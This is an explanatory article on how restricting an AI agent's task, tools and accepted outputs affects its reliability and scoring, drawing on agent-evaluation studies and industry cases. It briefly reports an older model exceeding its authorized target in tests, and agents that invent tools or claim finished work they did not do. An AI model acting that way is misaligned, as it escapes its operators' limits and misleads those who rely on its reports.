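# How restricting an AI agent's task and tools affects its reliability and makes its work possible to score

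## What restricting an agent means and why it matters for scoring

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again until it stops. Companies use agents for work such as repairing software and reviewing contracts. How well an agent does this work depends partly on the model and partly on how narrowly people define the task, which actions they allow, and what they accept as a finished result.

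A software company could ask an agent to "make this failing function handle empty input; these tests must pass", or it could ask the same agent to "improve our product". A function is a small piece of a program that takes an input and returns an output, and a test is a short program that runs the function and compares its output with the correct one. The first assignment specifies which code to change and when the work is done. The second leaves the agent to decide which of the product's faults matter and when to stop, and people could disagree about whether the product got better.

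### The loop and the program around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model outputs either a final message or a tool call, such as one to print the file that contains the failing function. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. With the code now in the prompt, the model may output a call to edit it, then one to run the tests, then another to edit the code again once the prompt includes the error message. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. A single user request can take hundreds of calls, so many harnesses also have a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds.

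A tool is an action the agent may call, and its tool set is the tools it can see at a given step. The harness presents each tool to the model as a name, a short description and a list of arguments. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. An agent can run almost any program on the machine through that one tool, so the number of tools in a set is a poor measure of how much the agent can do.

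Restricting an agent also means limiting what it can reach. A closed environment is a fixed set of files and services that contains everything the task needs, and the agent can reach nothing outside it. For the failing function, this would be a copy of the code and the software needed to run it, with no internet connection. Codex keeps its own shell tool inside a sandbox, which limits the folders the agent can write to and its access to the network, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere. Outside access caused a problem for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. For its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR gave an agent 18 real tasks from two public software projects. In several runs, the agent found the solution that a human programmer had already published on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. METR had to throw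 those runs out because a pass would have shown only that the agent could look up an answer.

The end of the loop is not evidence that the agent succeeded. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes with the message "Your flight has been booked". The agent succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Checking this requires a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects the agent's output. The tests attached to the failing function are a verifier. So is a compiler, which translates source code into a form a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A person with a list of requirements can also be a verifier.

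### Tractable and evaluable

Restricting an agent can make its task more tractable, meaning that the agent succeeds more often because it has fewer and easier decisions to make. It can also make the task evaluable, meaning that someone can tell whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's proposed standard for an evaluable task is that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a result passes.

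The failing function has both properties and "Improve our product" has neither, but a task can also have just one. A request for a four-line poem about rain is narrow, and any current model can meet it in seconds, yet two editors may well disagree about whether the poem is good. The designer could require eight syllables in each line, which a program could check, but the editors would still disagree about the poem. An open problem in mathematics is the reverse case. It may have gone unsolved for decades, but once somebody writes a proof in a formal language, a proof assistant (a program that accepts or rejects each step) can check it.

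A working system can also be restricted without being easy to score. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents for real users and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 deployed systems. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers. It looks up the coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order, so it has little room to deviate. Even so, the team learns whether the work was right only later, from financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

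That team's caution is typical. Sixteen of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of work in advance, and 68% of the surveyed systems took at most ten steps before a human intervened. Teams told the researchers that they deliberately gave up some capability for more control and reliability. This should work because errors add up over a long run of steps. But the study recorded teams' practices and stated reasons without testing the same agent with and without the limits, so it cannot show how much the limits improved reliability. Its data date from April to November 2025, and teams working with today's stronger models may allow longer runs.

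The difference between the two properties has economic consequences. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theoretical model that sorts work by what it costs to automate and what it costs humans to verify. Work that is cheap on both counts falls in the Safe Industrial Zone. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls in the Runaway Risk Zone, where each firm has a private incentive to deploy unchecked output. The model does not measure how much work falls in each zone. It suggests that treating restriction as a single benefit is dangerous, because a designer who makes an agent faster and more fluent at a task without adding a way to check the result moves the task towards the Runaway Risk Zone.

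In practice the two properties often support each other, because an agent can use a verifier while it works. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* attributes agents' success at programming partly to their ability to run the tests, read the failures and try again. This helps only if a failed attempt does little harm. *Properties of tasks that are good for Agents* (2026), a short personal list, includes the condition that a change which makes things worse can simply be discarded. METR, by contrast, hid its scoring tests from the agent so that the agent could not tailor its code to them. A designer with only one set of tests must therefore choose between showing it to the agent for better feedback and hiding it for a more trustworthy score.

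### Why checking can cost less than doing

A sudoku puzzle may take half an hour to solve, but checking a completed one takes a minute or two. The reader confirms that each row, column and box contains every digit once and that the printed clues are unchanged. In the July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei uses sudoku and crosswords as examples of tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve.

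An appendix to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) works out when this gap exists. Suppose a question has exactly one correct answer. Anyone who can produce that answer can check a candidate by comparing the two, so checking is at worst only slightly harder than producing. But someone who can only check must try candidates until one passes. If *S* is the set of all possible strings and *A* the set of correct ones, random guessing takes about |*S*| / |*A*| attempts on average. For a single correct answer of 20 letters, that is 26²⁰, or roughly 2 × 10²⁸ attempts. Many problems have better methods than guessing, and the paper's general claim that producing the answer is harder rests on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

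The gap in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it can close or reverse as the number of correct answers grows. The producer needs only one acceptable answer and can pick a safe one, but the verifier has to judge whatever answer it receives, including borderline cases. This is why the poem about rain is hard to score, and why designers narrow what they will accept. If only one exact output counts, scoring is easy, but the agent has fewer ways to succeed, so a restriction that makes a task easier to score can make it harder to do.

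Many checks also take little effort because they examine very little. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on automated testing, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, unless they are divisible by 100 but not by 400. Given the input 1900, the function returns "false". The oracle can confirm this only if it has a source for the fact that 1900 was not a leap year. The choice of inputs matters just as much. A faulty function that checks only for divisibility by 4 would pass a test suite limited to 2024 and 2000, because it gives the right answer for both.

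A check that is easy to run usually takes a lot of work to build, because a person has to figure out the right answers and which cases are worth trying. After that, it can run thousands of times with almost no further effort. For an assignment that an agent will do only once, reading the result may well take less work than building a check for it.

### What a designer can restrict

A designer can restrict three things: the task, the tools and the accepted outputs.

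Restricting the task means making decisions before the agent starts. A vague wish to improve a product can become a list of specific changes, each its own assignment. Anthropic did something similar in an experiment with long programming jobs, in which one agent broke a product specification into a list of tasks and a coding agent then built the features one at a time.

Restricting an agent's tools removes actions it can take, or ways it can get an action wrong. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed lets its agent read the company's live systems but not change them; the agent writes bug reports, and engineers decide what to do about them. Other restrictions are much smaller. When Anthropic built an agent to fix software faults, the model moved between folders and then made mistakes with file locations given relative to the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to require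 the full path every time, which stopped the mistakes and still let the agent do everything it could do before.

One way to restrict an agent is to limit which outputs the verifier accepts. For example, the verifier might require that certain tests pass or that a reservation exist in the database. This doesn't limit how the agent does the work, so a company can give an agent a broad task and powerful tools and still be strict about the result.

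### The checks that software inherited and law lacks

Programmers used compilers and tests to catch one another's mistakes long before agents existed, and the same checks work on code that a model wrote. METR scored its agent with tests that human programmers had written for their own solutions to the same tasks. Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as rare in having such checks. Most of the other agents in their interviews had no fast, automatic way to tell whether their output was correct, and 74% of the survey respondents who reported their evaluation methods relied on people to check it.

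These inherited checks were only one part of how programmers judged each other's work, since a colleague would normally read the code as well. METR's results show how much that reading can catch. Its agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. The researchers then closely read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and found that none was ready to add to the project without changes. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The sample is tiny and the model is old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But any model's work could pass these tests without being ready to use, because none of the tests checked the documentation.

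Lawyers have always checked each other's work too, but mostly by reading it, and they had no equivalent of the compiler to pass on. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) separates the legal questions that a program could settle from those it could not. Filing deadlines, tax computations and cross-references between statutes leave no room for competing interpretations once the rules and facts are fixed, but competent lawyers can disagree about whether someone acted reasonably. Even a short rule can raise both kinds of question. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles or a tank put there as a war memorial.

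Work of this second kind is usually scored with a rubric instead of a test. A rubric is a written list of requirements that a lawyer or a model checks the document against. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark this way. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that the instructions average fifty words, about what a partner might send to a junior colleague, and that the agent has to work out which documents matter. The task is loosely specified, but the environment and the accepted outputs are restricted. The agent works within a closed set of files for one client's matter, and experts had to write more than 75,000 requirements for the outputs across some 1,250 tasks, or about 60 per task, before any agent could be scored.

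## Narrowing the task before the agent starts

Before the agent starts, the designer narrows its task by deciding on the goal, the inputs, the form of the output, what the agent may change, a limit on steps or money, and when the agent must stop. Each decision takes a choice away from the agent and rules out some work it could otherwise have done.

A small clerical job illustrates most of these decisions. Lovin and Wallsten (2025), in *From Simple to Impossible*, asked agents to download data from the US Federal Communications Commission's broadband map website. The agents used a web browser. At each step, the model received a screenshot and returned an action, such as a click. The researchers wrote four versions of the request and ran each one 25 times on each of six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between October 2024 and October 2025. The oldest model missed the last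 version because Anthropic had retired it.

### What the designer fixes

The narrowest request asked for the most recent fiber data for Iowa, which is a single file, and told the agent which button to click. Agents completed it in 52% of runs. Another request asked for all the fiber data for Iowa, by which the researchers meant every past release. No agent managed that in 150 runs, and most downloaded only the latest file. Naming one file gives the agent a clear end point, but a user who wanted to see a trend would need the earlier releases too.

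Fixing the inputs means deciding what the agent will know. The tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that the nonprofit METR updates, are self-contained, and the human professionals who attempt them generally get the same instructions as the agents. Matching the instructions makes the comparison fair, but self-contained tasks exclude the earlier conversations and familiarity with a project that most real work draws on. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

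A fixed output format makes scoring easier but can exclude reasonable attempts. When asked for all the fiber data, Claude 4 downloaded the latest file and some summary tables in 68% of its runs. Lovin and Wallsten thought this came closer to the request than what the other models did but still had to count it as a failure.

Limits on what the agent may change can be instructions or barriers. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let the agent write only inside a sandbox, where rule-based checks run before any change reaches the live system. One team gives its agent simplified commands that hide the live system's details, and another gives the agent the same permissions as the person using it. An instruction is weaker because the agent can ignore it. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target.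 The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but one test is a poor reason to remove a barrier, since a barrier doesn't hinder an agent that stays within its limits.

A budget limits the cost of a bad run and ensures that a person looks at the work again. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 47% of deployed systems take fewer than five steps before a human intervenes. But if the budget is too small, failures are hard to interpret, because the agent may have been on the right track when the budget ran out. METR therefore checks after a set of runs whether the model had enough tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for).

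The stopping rule is easy to neglect, but many of the scores in the broadband study depended on it. Claude 3.7 got the right file in all 25 runs of the narrowest request, but in 24 of them it downloaded the file again, apparently without detecting that it already had it. The researchers did not count those runs as full successes, so its score was 4%. A harness that ended the run when the right file arrived would have raised the score to 100% without any change to the model. OpenAI's model instead stopped to ask permission so often that the researchers set up an automatic reply telling it to proceed.

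### The arithmetic of long tasks

The usual argument for short tasks assumes that an agent gets each of a task's *n* steps right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that one wrong step ruins the whole task. The agent then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

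Narrowing a task can reduce the number of steps or raise *p*, the probability of success at each step. Cutting a task from 100 steps to 20, with *p* at 0.99, raises the overall success rate from 0.37 to 0.82. Raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.99 in a 20-step task increases it by almost the same amount.

Splitting a 100-step task into five pieces of 20 steps makes it more reliable only if somebody checks each piece before the next one begins. Without those checks, each piece succeeds 82% of the time and the whole task still succeeds only 37% of the time. If the checks are always right and the agent gets one fresh attempt at any failed piece, each piece succeeds 97% of the time and the whole task 84% of the time.

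An agent that notices its own mistakes gets a similar benefit. If it makes an error on 5% of steps but repairs four out of five of those errors, its effective success rate per step is 0.99, and its chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 0.36 to 0.82. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for an agent that can run tests and read the failures. It can also be too optimistic, because mistakes repeat. On the broadband site, Claude 3.5 chose Iowa from a menu and then tried to scroll down the page with the menu still open, which changed the selection to Louisiana. In most of its runs it got stuck repeating this error, so thirty more steps would not have helped.

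### How well the formula fits real agents

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is *p*ⁿ with minutes in place of steps. The agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, *T*, and its chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*T*. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing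 a two-hour task. Under this formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Human results did not fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that pooling people of different abilities would produce the same pattern, even if each person failed at a constant rate.

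AI agents did not fit a constant failure rate either. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*, which lets the failure rate change as a task goes on. The probability of success becomes 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/*T*)ᵏ, and *k* = 1 gives Ord's original formula. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, while humans had about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

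At *k* = 0.6, shortening a task improves reliability less than *p*ⁿ suggests. An agent facing a task twice as long as its horizon succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 25% under the simple formula. On a task a tenth as long as its horizon, it succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 93% under the formula. The size of this shortfall is unknown when the required success rate is very high, because Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, yet Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long.

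Even if agents don't repair their errors, the overall failure rate may appear to fall because it combines tasks that are harder per minute with easier ones. METR's results for GPT-5, an August 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, support this explanation because much of the model's failure depended on which task it received. Of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded on all six runs (METR's usual number) for fewer than 2% of the tasks.

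*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess player's, so that success depends on the gap between the agent's rating and the task's. This account doesn't require a chain of steps. METR's own curve has the same form, with the odds of success equal to (*T*/*t*) raised to a power that METR estimates for each model. The two accounts explain the data about equally well but have different implications for design. If failures come from long chains, a designer should cut the task into pieces and check the work between them. Cutting is less reliable if failures come from difficulty, because it helps only when it removes or simplifies the hard part, and the designer has to run the agent on the task several times to find that part.

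### Time horizons in 2026

Time horizons have grown quickly. In a March note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at just under 12 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

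The trend is more dependable than any single estimate. Removing the public tasks cut the March estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long humans take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

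Length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Cutting a five-hour task to half an hour should therefore help much more than cutting a half-hour task to three minutes. Even short tasks are not always safe, since METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy.

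The kind of work can matter more than its length. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen than for software work, partly because models perceived images poorly. That helps explain why agents in late 2025 failed at downloads that Lovin and Wallsten say take a person under a minute.

METR's older tasks were narrow, and a program could score them against clear criteria. Its November update included more open-ended work, and the results were much weaker. METR staff found none of the model-designed AI evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, where none of six models met the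 standard Epoch expects of an employee on tasks from its own work. A week-long horizon therefore supports giving agents longer well-specified tasks much more strongly than it supports no longer specifying them.

### More steps and vaguer instructions

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of tools that a request required. Its 5,670 requests draw on 1,228 working tools from ten areas, such as travel and finance, and each has a reference list of the tools that would answer it. A model scored an exact match if it chose precisely the tools on the list. As the list grew from three tools to more than ten, every model's score fell, most steeply between three and five. The scores of OpenAI's o4-mini and Moonshot AI's Kimi-k2 collapsed beyond seven tools. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

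He and colleagues call the step from short to medium-length lists the main bottleneck, but *p*ⁿ alone would produce an early drop. A model with a 90% chance of choosing each tool correctly scores 73% on three tools, 59% on five and 48% on seven, so its score falls more between three and five tools than between five and seven. The sudden collapse after seven is harder to explain this way and may reflect a real limit in those two models.

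The researchers also wrote indirect versions of many requests. One asked for hotels "with good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score. These versions required the same tools as the originals, but Claude 4's exact matches fell from 85% to 45%.

Lovin and Wallsten, by contrast, found no clear effect of wording. Dropping the instruction to click the "Download" button lowered complete success by 8.6 percentage points, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.214). Task complexity had much larger effects. Needing several years of data lowered the chance of making any progress by 24 points, and needing an analysis lowered it by a further 37.

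The two findings are compatible because the studies removed different kinds of information. An agent looking at the broadband site could see the button, so the instruction added little. The indirect requests in TRAJECT-Bench left the model to infer which tools the user needed. A designer therefore gains most by stating what the agent cannot find out for itself. The broadband study also contains a hint that wording matters when the model has to infer what the user wants. When the request mentioned December 2022 and December 2024, several models fetched older releases, which none had done when asked for "all" the data. They most often missed the release for 2023, the year the request did not name.

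### Fixed workflows and free agents

A designer can go further and fix the order of the steps. A fixed workflow uses ordinary code to select each step and call the model for it, instead of letting the agent choose what to do next.

In 2024, two research systems for repairing software faults prompted debate about how much freedom to give a model. SWE-agent, by Yang and colleagues, gave the model commands for searching, editing and running code and let it choose among them. Agentless, by Xia and colleagues, followed a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing candidate repairs and selecting one. Agentless repaired more faults than the open-source agents then available, at low cost. The comparison did not isolate the effect of freedom, since Agentless also generated many candidates for each fault, but it showed that letting that year's models choose their own steps was not always worth the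 cost.

Companies mostly chose fixed sequences too. Some workflows in Pan and colleagues' interviews have more than 20 subtasks, and the agent can choose how to act only within each subtask. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a set plan, and that team used a sandbox with rigorous automatic checks.

Fixed workflows need maintenance because teams tune the instructions and the sequence of steps to a particular model's behavior, and switching to a newer model can break the workflow. One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

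Restrictions set before the agent starts also fail when the right next step depends on the result of the previous one. In a small test in TRAJECT-Bench, Claude 4 found the exact tools for only 3% of indirect requests when the harness picked a set of tools once, from the wording of the request. When the harness picked again before every step, the figure was 47%. For explicit requests, which already indicated the tools needed, picking only once did little harm (89% against 93%).

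METR describes its typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody could list the steps of such a task beforehand. As models have become able to finish these tasks, the case for fixing the order of steps in advance has weakened for work with good checks. It remains strong where each step is a known business procedure, or where a wrong step would do damage before anyone noticed.

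### How narrowing goes wrong

A designer can specify a task so fully that little work remains for the agent. Lovin and Wallsten concluded that the only reliable way to get the older broadband data was to list every release in the request, which removes much of the benefit of automation. Someone must first visit the site and find the releases, which is most of the job, so a high score on such a task partly reflects the work of the person who wrote the instructions.

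Narrowing can also remove something the task needs. The last broadband request asked how many locations in Iowa gained fiber each year, which requires a calculation on large files. Google's model could operate only a web browser, so it was certain to fail. A designer who saw only the 0% score might blame the model. By first trying the task by hand, with exactly the agent's files and tools, the designer would discover the missing tool before running any agent.

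The hardest fault to see is a subtask that succeeds without helping to complete the whole task. In that same request, Claude 4.5 downloaded the data for all three years in all 25 runs, but it kept downloading years again that it already had and never answered the question about Iowa. If the designer had made the download a separate task and accepted repeated downloads, the agent would have scored 100% on it.

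## Choosing a small set of tools

Google's model failed the last broadband request because it had no tool for calculating with large files. Giving an agent every available tool could prevent such failures, but each extra tool lengthens the prompt and gives the model another way to choose wrongly.

### How extra tools cause errors

A model keeps nothing between queries, so most harnesses resend the description of every visible tool each time. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a system in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. Sending those descriptions twenty times would take about 1.1 million tokens. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but the model still has to choose among 58 tools.

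The choice is hardest when several tools look suitable. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives the example of moving a dentist appointment to 4 PM. The agent has to search the calendar for the appointment's ID and then update that event. If it can also see a tool for creating events, it may add a second appointment and leave the old one in place. If it tries to update the event before searching, it won't have the ID. Tools with nearly the same name, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, are easy to mix up, and a mistaken call to a tool that sends or deletes something can do lasting damage. Babu and Iyer propose making a new selection of visible tools at every step.

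An agent can also pick the right tool but give it the wrong arguments. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which skewed the results until engineers improved the tool's description. The guide also recommends precise argument names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`.

Some models call a tool just because it is available, and a tool can reduce a model's accuracy even if the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 questions that models could answer from memory, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. They put each question to six models, with and without a related tool that could not help, such as one for looking up the current weather. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was available. Llama 3.3 70B called the useless tool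 in 76% of trials and answered only 38% of the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called it in only 7.8% of trials but answered even fewer questions correctly, 23.4%. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the tool was available.

The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-OSS 20B lost about one percentage point and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, but across the models such an instruction also prevented some calls that the task needed.

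Stronger models seem to cope better with irrelevant tools. *ToolMATH* (2026) gave models mathematics problems with the tools needed to solve them, then added five distracting tools. Claude 4.6's score fell from 98.4% to 97.8%, and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini's fell from 57.9% to 55.3%. GPT-5 scored 99.2% both times, but it called a tool on only about one problem in twenty, so it rarely had to choose between them. Mathematics may also be a lenient test, because a strong model can often solve the problem without tools. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), where tasks depend on many connected tools, success rates fell for several of the four models as the number of irrelevant tools grew.

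### How missing tools cause failures

A missing tool can lower an agent's success rate far more than an extra one. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, ran an agent on tau-bench Retail, a benchmark in which the agent serves a simulated customer of an online shop and passes if the shop's database ends up in the right state. The agent had up to seven tools for looking up information, such as order details, and always kept its tools for making changes. With exactly the lookup tools that each task required, its success rate over 67 tasks was 0.67. When the researchers removed one required tool from each task, choosing the one a model had rated least necessary, the rate fell to 0.24, so even the lowest-rated required tool was often essential.

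A test of 67 tasks can show that a tool is essential, but not reliably that one is slightly distracting. The agent's success rate with all seven lookup tools was 0.58, which might suggest that the extra tools distracted it. When the researchers had a different model play the customer, however, the rate was 0.66 both with all seven tools and with only the required ones. Removing a required tool still cut the rate to 0.21.

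Feng and colleagues express the trade-off as a payoff. If *G* is the set of tools a task requires and *A* is the set the agent receives, then

*U*(*A*) = **1**[*G* ⊆ *A*] − *λ* Σ *c*ⱼ

The first term is 1 if the agent has every required tool and 0 otherwise. The sum adds up the costs *c*ⱼ of the tools in *A*, and *λ* sets their weight relative to success. If the next tool costs 1 and *λ* is 0.12, adding that tool and stopping there is worthwhile when it has at least a 12% chance of completing the required set. A tool can therefore be worth including even if the agent probably won't need it. If two required tools are missing, neither completes the set alone, so the designer has to consider adding both.

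The researchers trained a program to make this decision before each task, using a ranked list of tools. The program gave the agent an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools. The agent's success rate was 0.67 with one simulated customer and 0.63 with the other.

A missing tool doesn't always produce a visible error. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that many agents without a suitable tool invent one or misuse an irrelevant one, even in simple cases. Under the scoring rules of *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent whose tools cannot achieve the goal should say that it cannot complete the task. It gets no credit for abstaining if it silently works around the gap or claims to have finished.

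It is also hard to tell whether a task is impossible without a particular tool. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removed tools that its method had identified as critical to tasks, to make them impossible. People checked 283 of these tasks and confirmed that just over 94% were impossible, so an agent might still have completed a few. The agent in the retail test likewise completed 16 of its 67 tasks without a tool that the benchmark listed as required.

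### GitHub Copilot's shorter list

GitHub reduced the default tool set for Copilot, its coding agent, in the VS Code editor from about 40 tools to 13. It chose the 13 based on usage statistics and performance data. They let the agent view a project's structure, read and edit files, search, and run terminal commands. With the full set, the agent had ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly and made unnecessary calls.

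In GitHub's tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shorter list raised success rates by 2 to 5 percentage points on benchmarks including SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) and SWE-bench Verified (real bugs in public software projects). Users also waited an average of 190 milliseconds less for the first token of a response and 400 milliseconds less for the whole response. The gain in success is modest, and GitHub's announcement gives no margin of error. A 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks is ten tasks, which could be chance if GitHub ran the test only once, though a 5-point gain would be harder to attribute to chance.

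GitHub kept the other built-in tools but put them into four groups, such as one for testing and one for interacting with web pages, which the agent can open when it needs them. It also groups the tools that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside services offer tools to agents, because these can bring the total into the hundreds. GitHub first used a language model to group them, but this was slow, produced an unpredictable number of groups, and sometimes left tools out. It now converts each tool into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and groups tools with similar embeddings.

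But once the tools were grouped, the agent often opened the wrong group. When asked to fix a bug and merge the fix into another branch, it would open the search tools, then the documentation tools, then the local version-control tools, before finding the merge tool. GitHub therefore compares the embedding of the user's request with the embeddings of all the tools before the agent starts, and makes the closest matches visible immediately.

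GitHub measures this routing by how often the right tool is already visible when the model needs it. The figure was 94.5% with embeddings, 87.5% when a language model selected the tools, and 69.0% with the default fixed list. A harness that showed every tool would score 100%, so the measure is useful only alongside the number of tools shown. In live use, the right group was already open for 72% of tool calls in the preview version of the editor, compared with 19% in the standard version, which used the older method. People who choose a preview version may work differently from other users, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

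### Vercel's shell and the SQL test

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, made a more drastic cut to the tools of its internal agent, d0. The agent answers employees' questions about company data by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. In *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, Qu describes replacing most of d0's special tools with a shell tool like Codex's. The agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

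Those percentages come from five queries. The old version answered four of them and the new version answered all five, according to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025). The improvement isn't statistically significant, although ZenML says it is. If the two versions were equally good, a single failure in ten runs would come from the old version half the time.

The savings are more persuasive. The average time per query fell from 275 seconds to 77, and average token use fell from about 102,000 to 61,000. On the hardest query, the old agent failed after 100 steps, while the new one succeeded in 19. But ZenML notes that Vercel may have switched to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, at the same time, which would explain some of the improvement.

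The old version had 18 tools, including one for finding how tables connect and one for checking a query's syntax. Engineers built them because they expected the model to get lost in the database. The new version has two tools, the shell and one that runs SQL. The agent uses the shell to search and read files that document the data, then writes its query. Vercel's engineers credit the quality of those files for the agent's performance and warn that an agent with poor documentation would only produce bad queries faster.

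A follow-up test seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Goyal (2026), in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, gave three agents the same questions about software issues and proposed code changes, such as how many open issues mentioned security. One agent queried a database with SQL, another used a shell to search files containing the same data, and the third had only simple tools for searching and reading those files. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

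| Agent's tools | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | $0.51 | 45 s |
| Shell | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 s |
| Search and read files | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 s |

Some of the shell agent's failures came from the shell tool, which was so slow with 68,000 files that commands timed out, and from five questions whose expected answers were ambiguous or wrong. After Goyal and Vercel's engineers fixed these problems, the gap narrowed significantly. An agent with both SQL and a shell was then the most reliable. It ran a query and checked the result against the files, and used about twice as many tokens as the agent with SQL alone.

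The two cases are compatible because Vercel's agent kept its SQL tool. It used the shell to find out what the data meant and SQL to retrieve it. Goyal's shell agent had to retrieve data with text commands, which are much worse than SQL for counting and matching thousands of records. A tool that fits the structure of the data can therefore be worth adding even when the agent could manage without it.

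### The number of tools and what they permit

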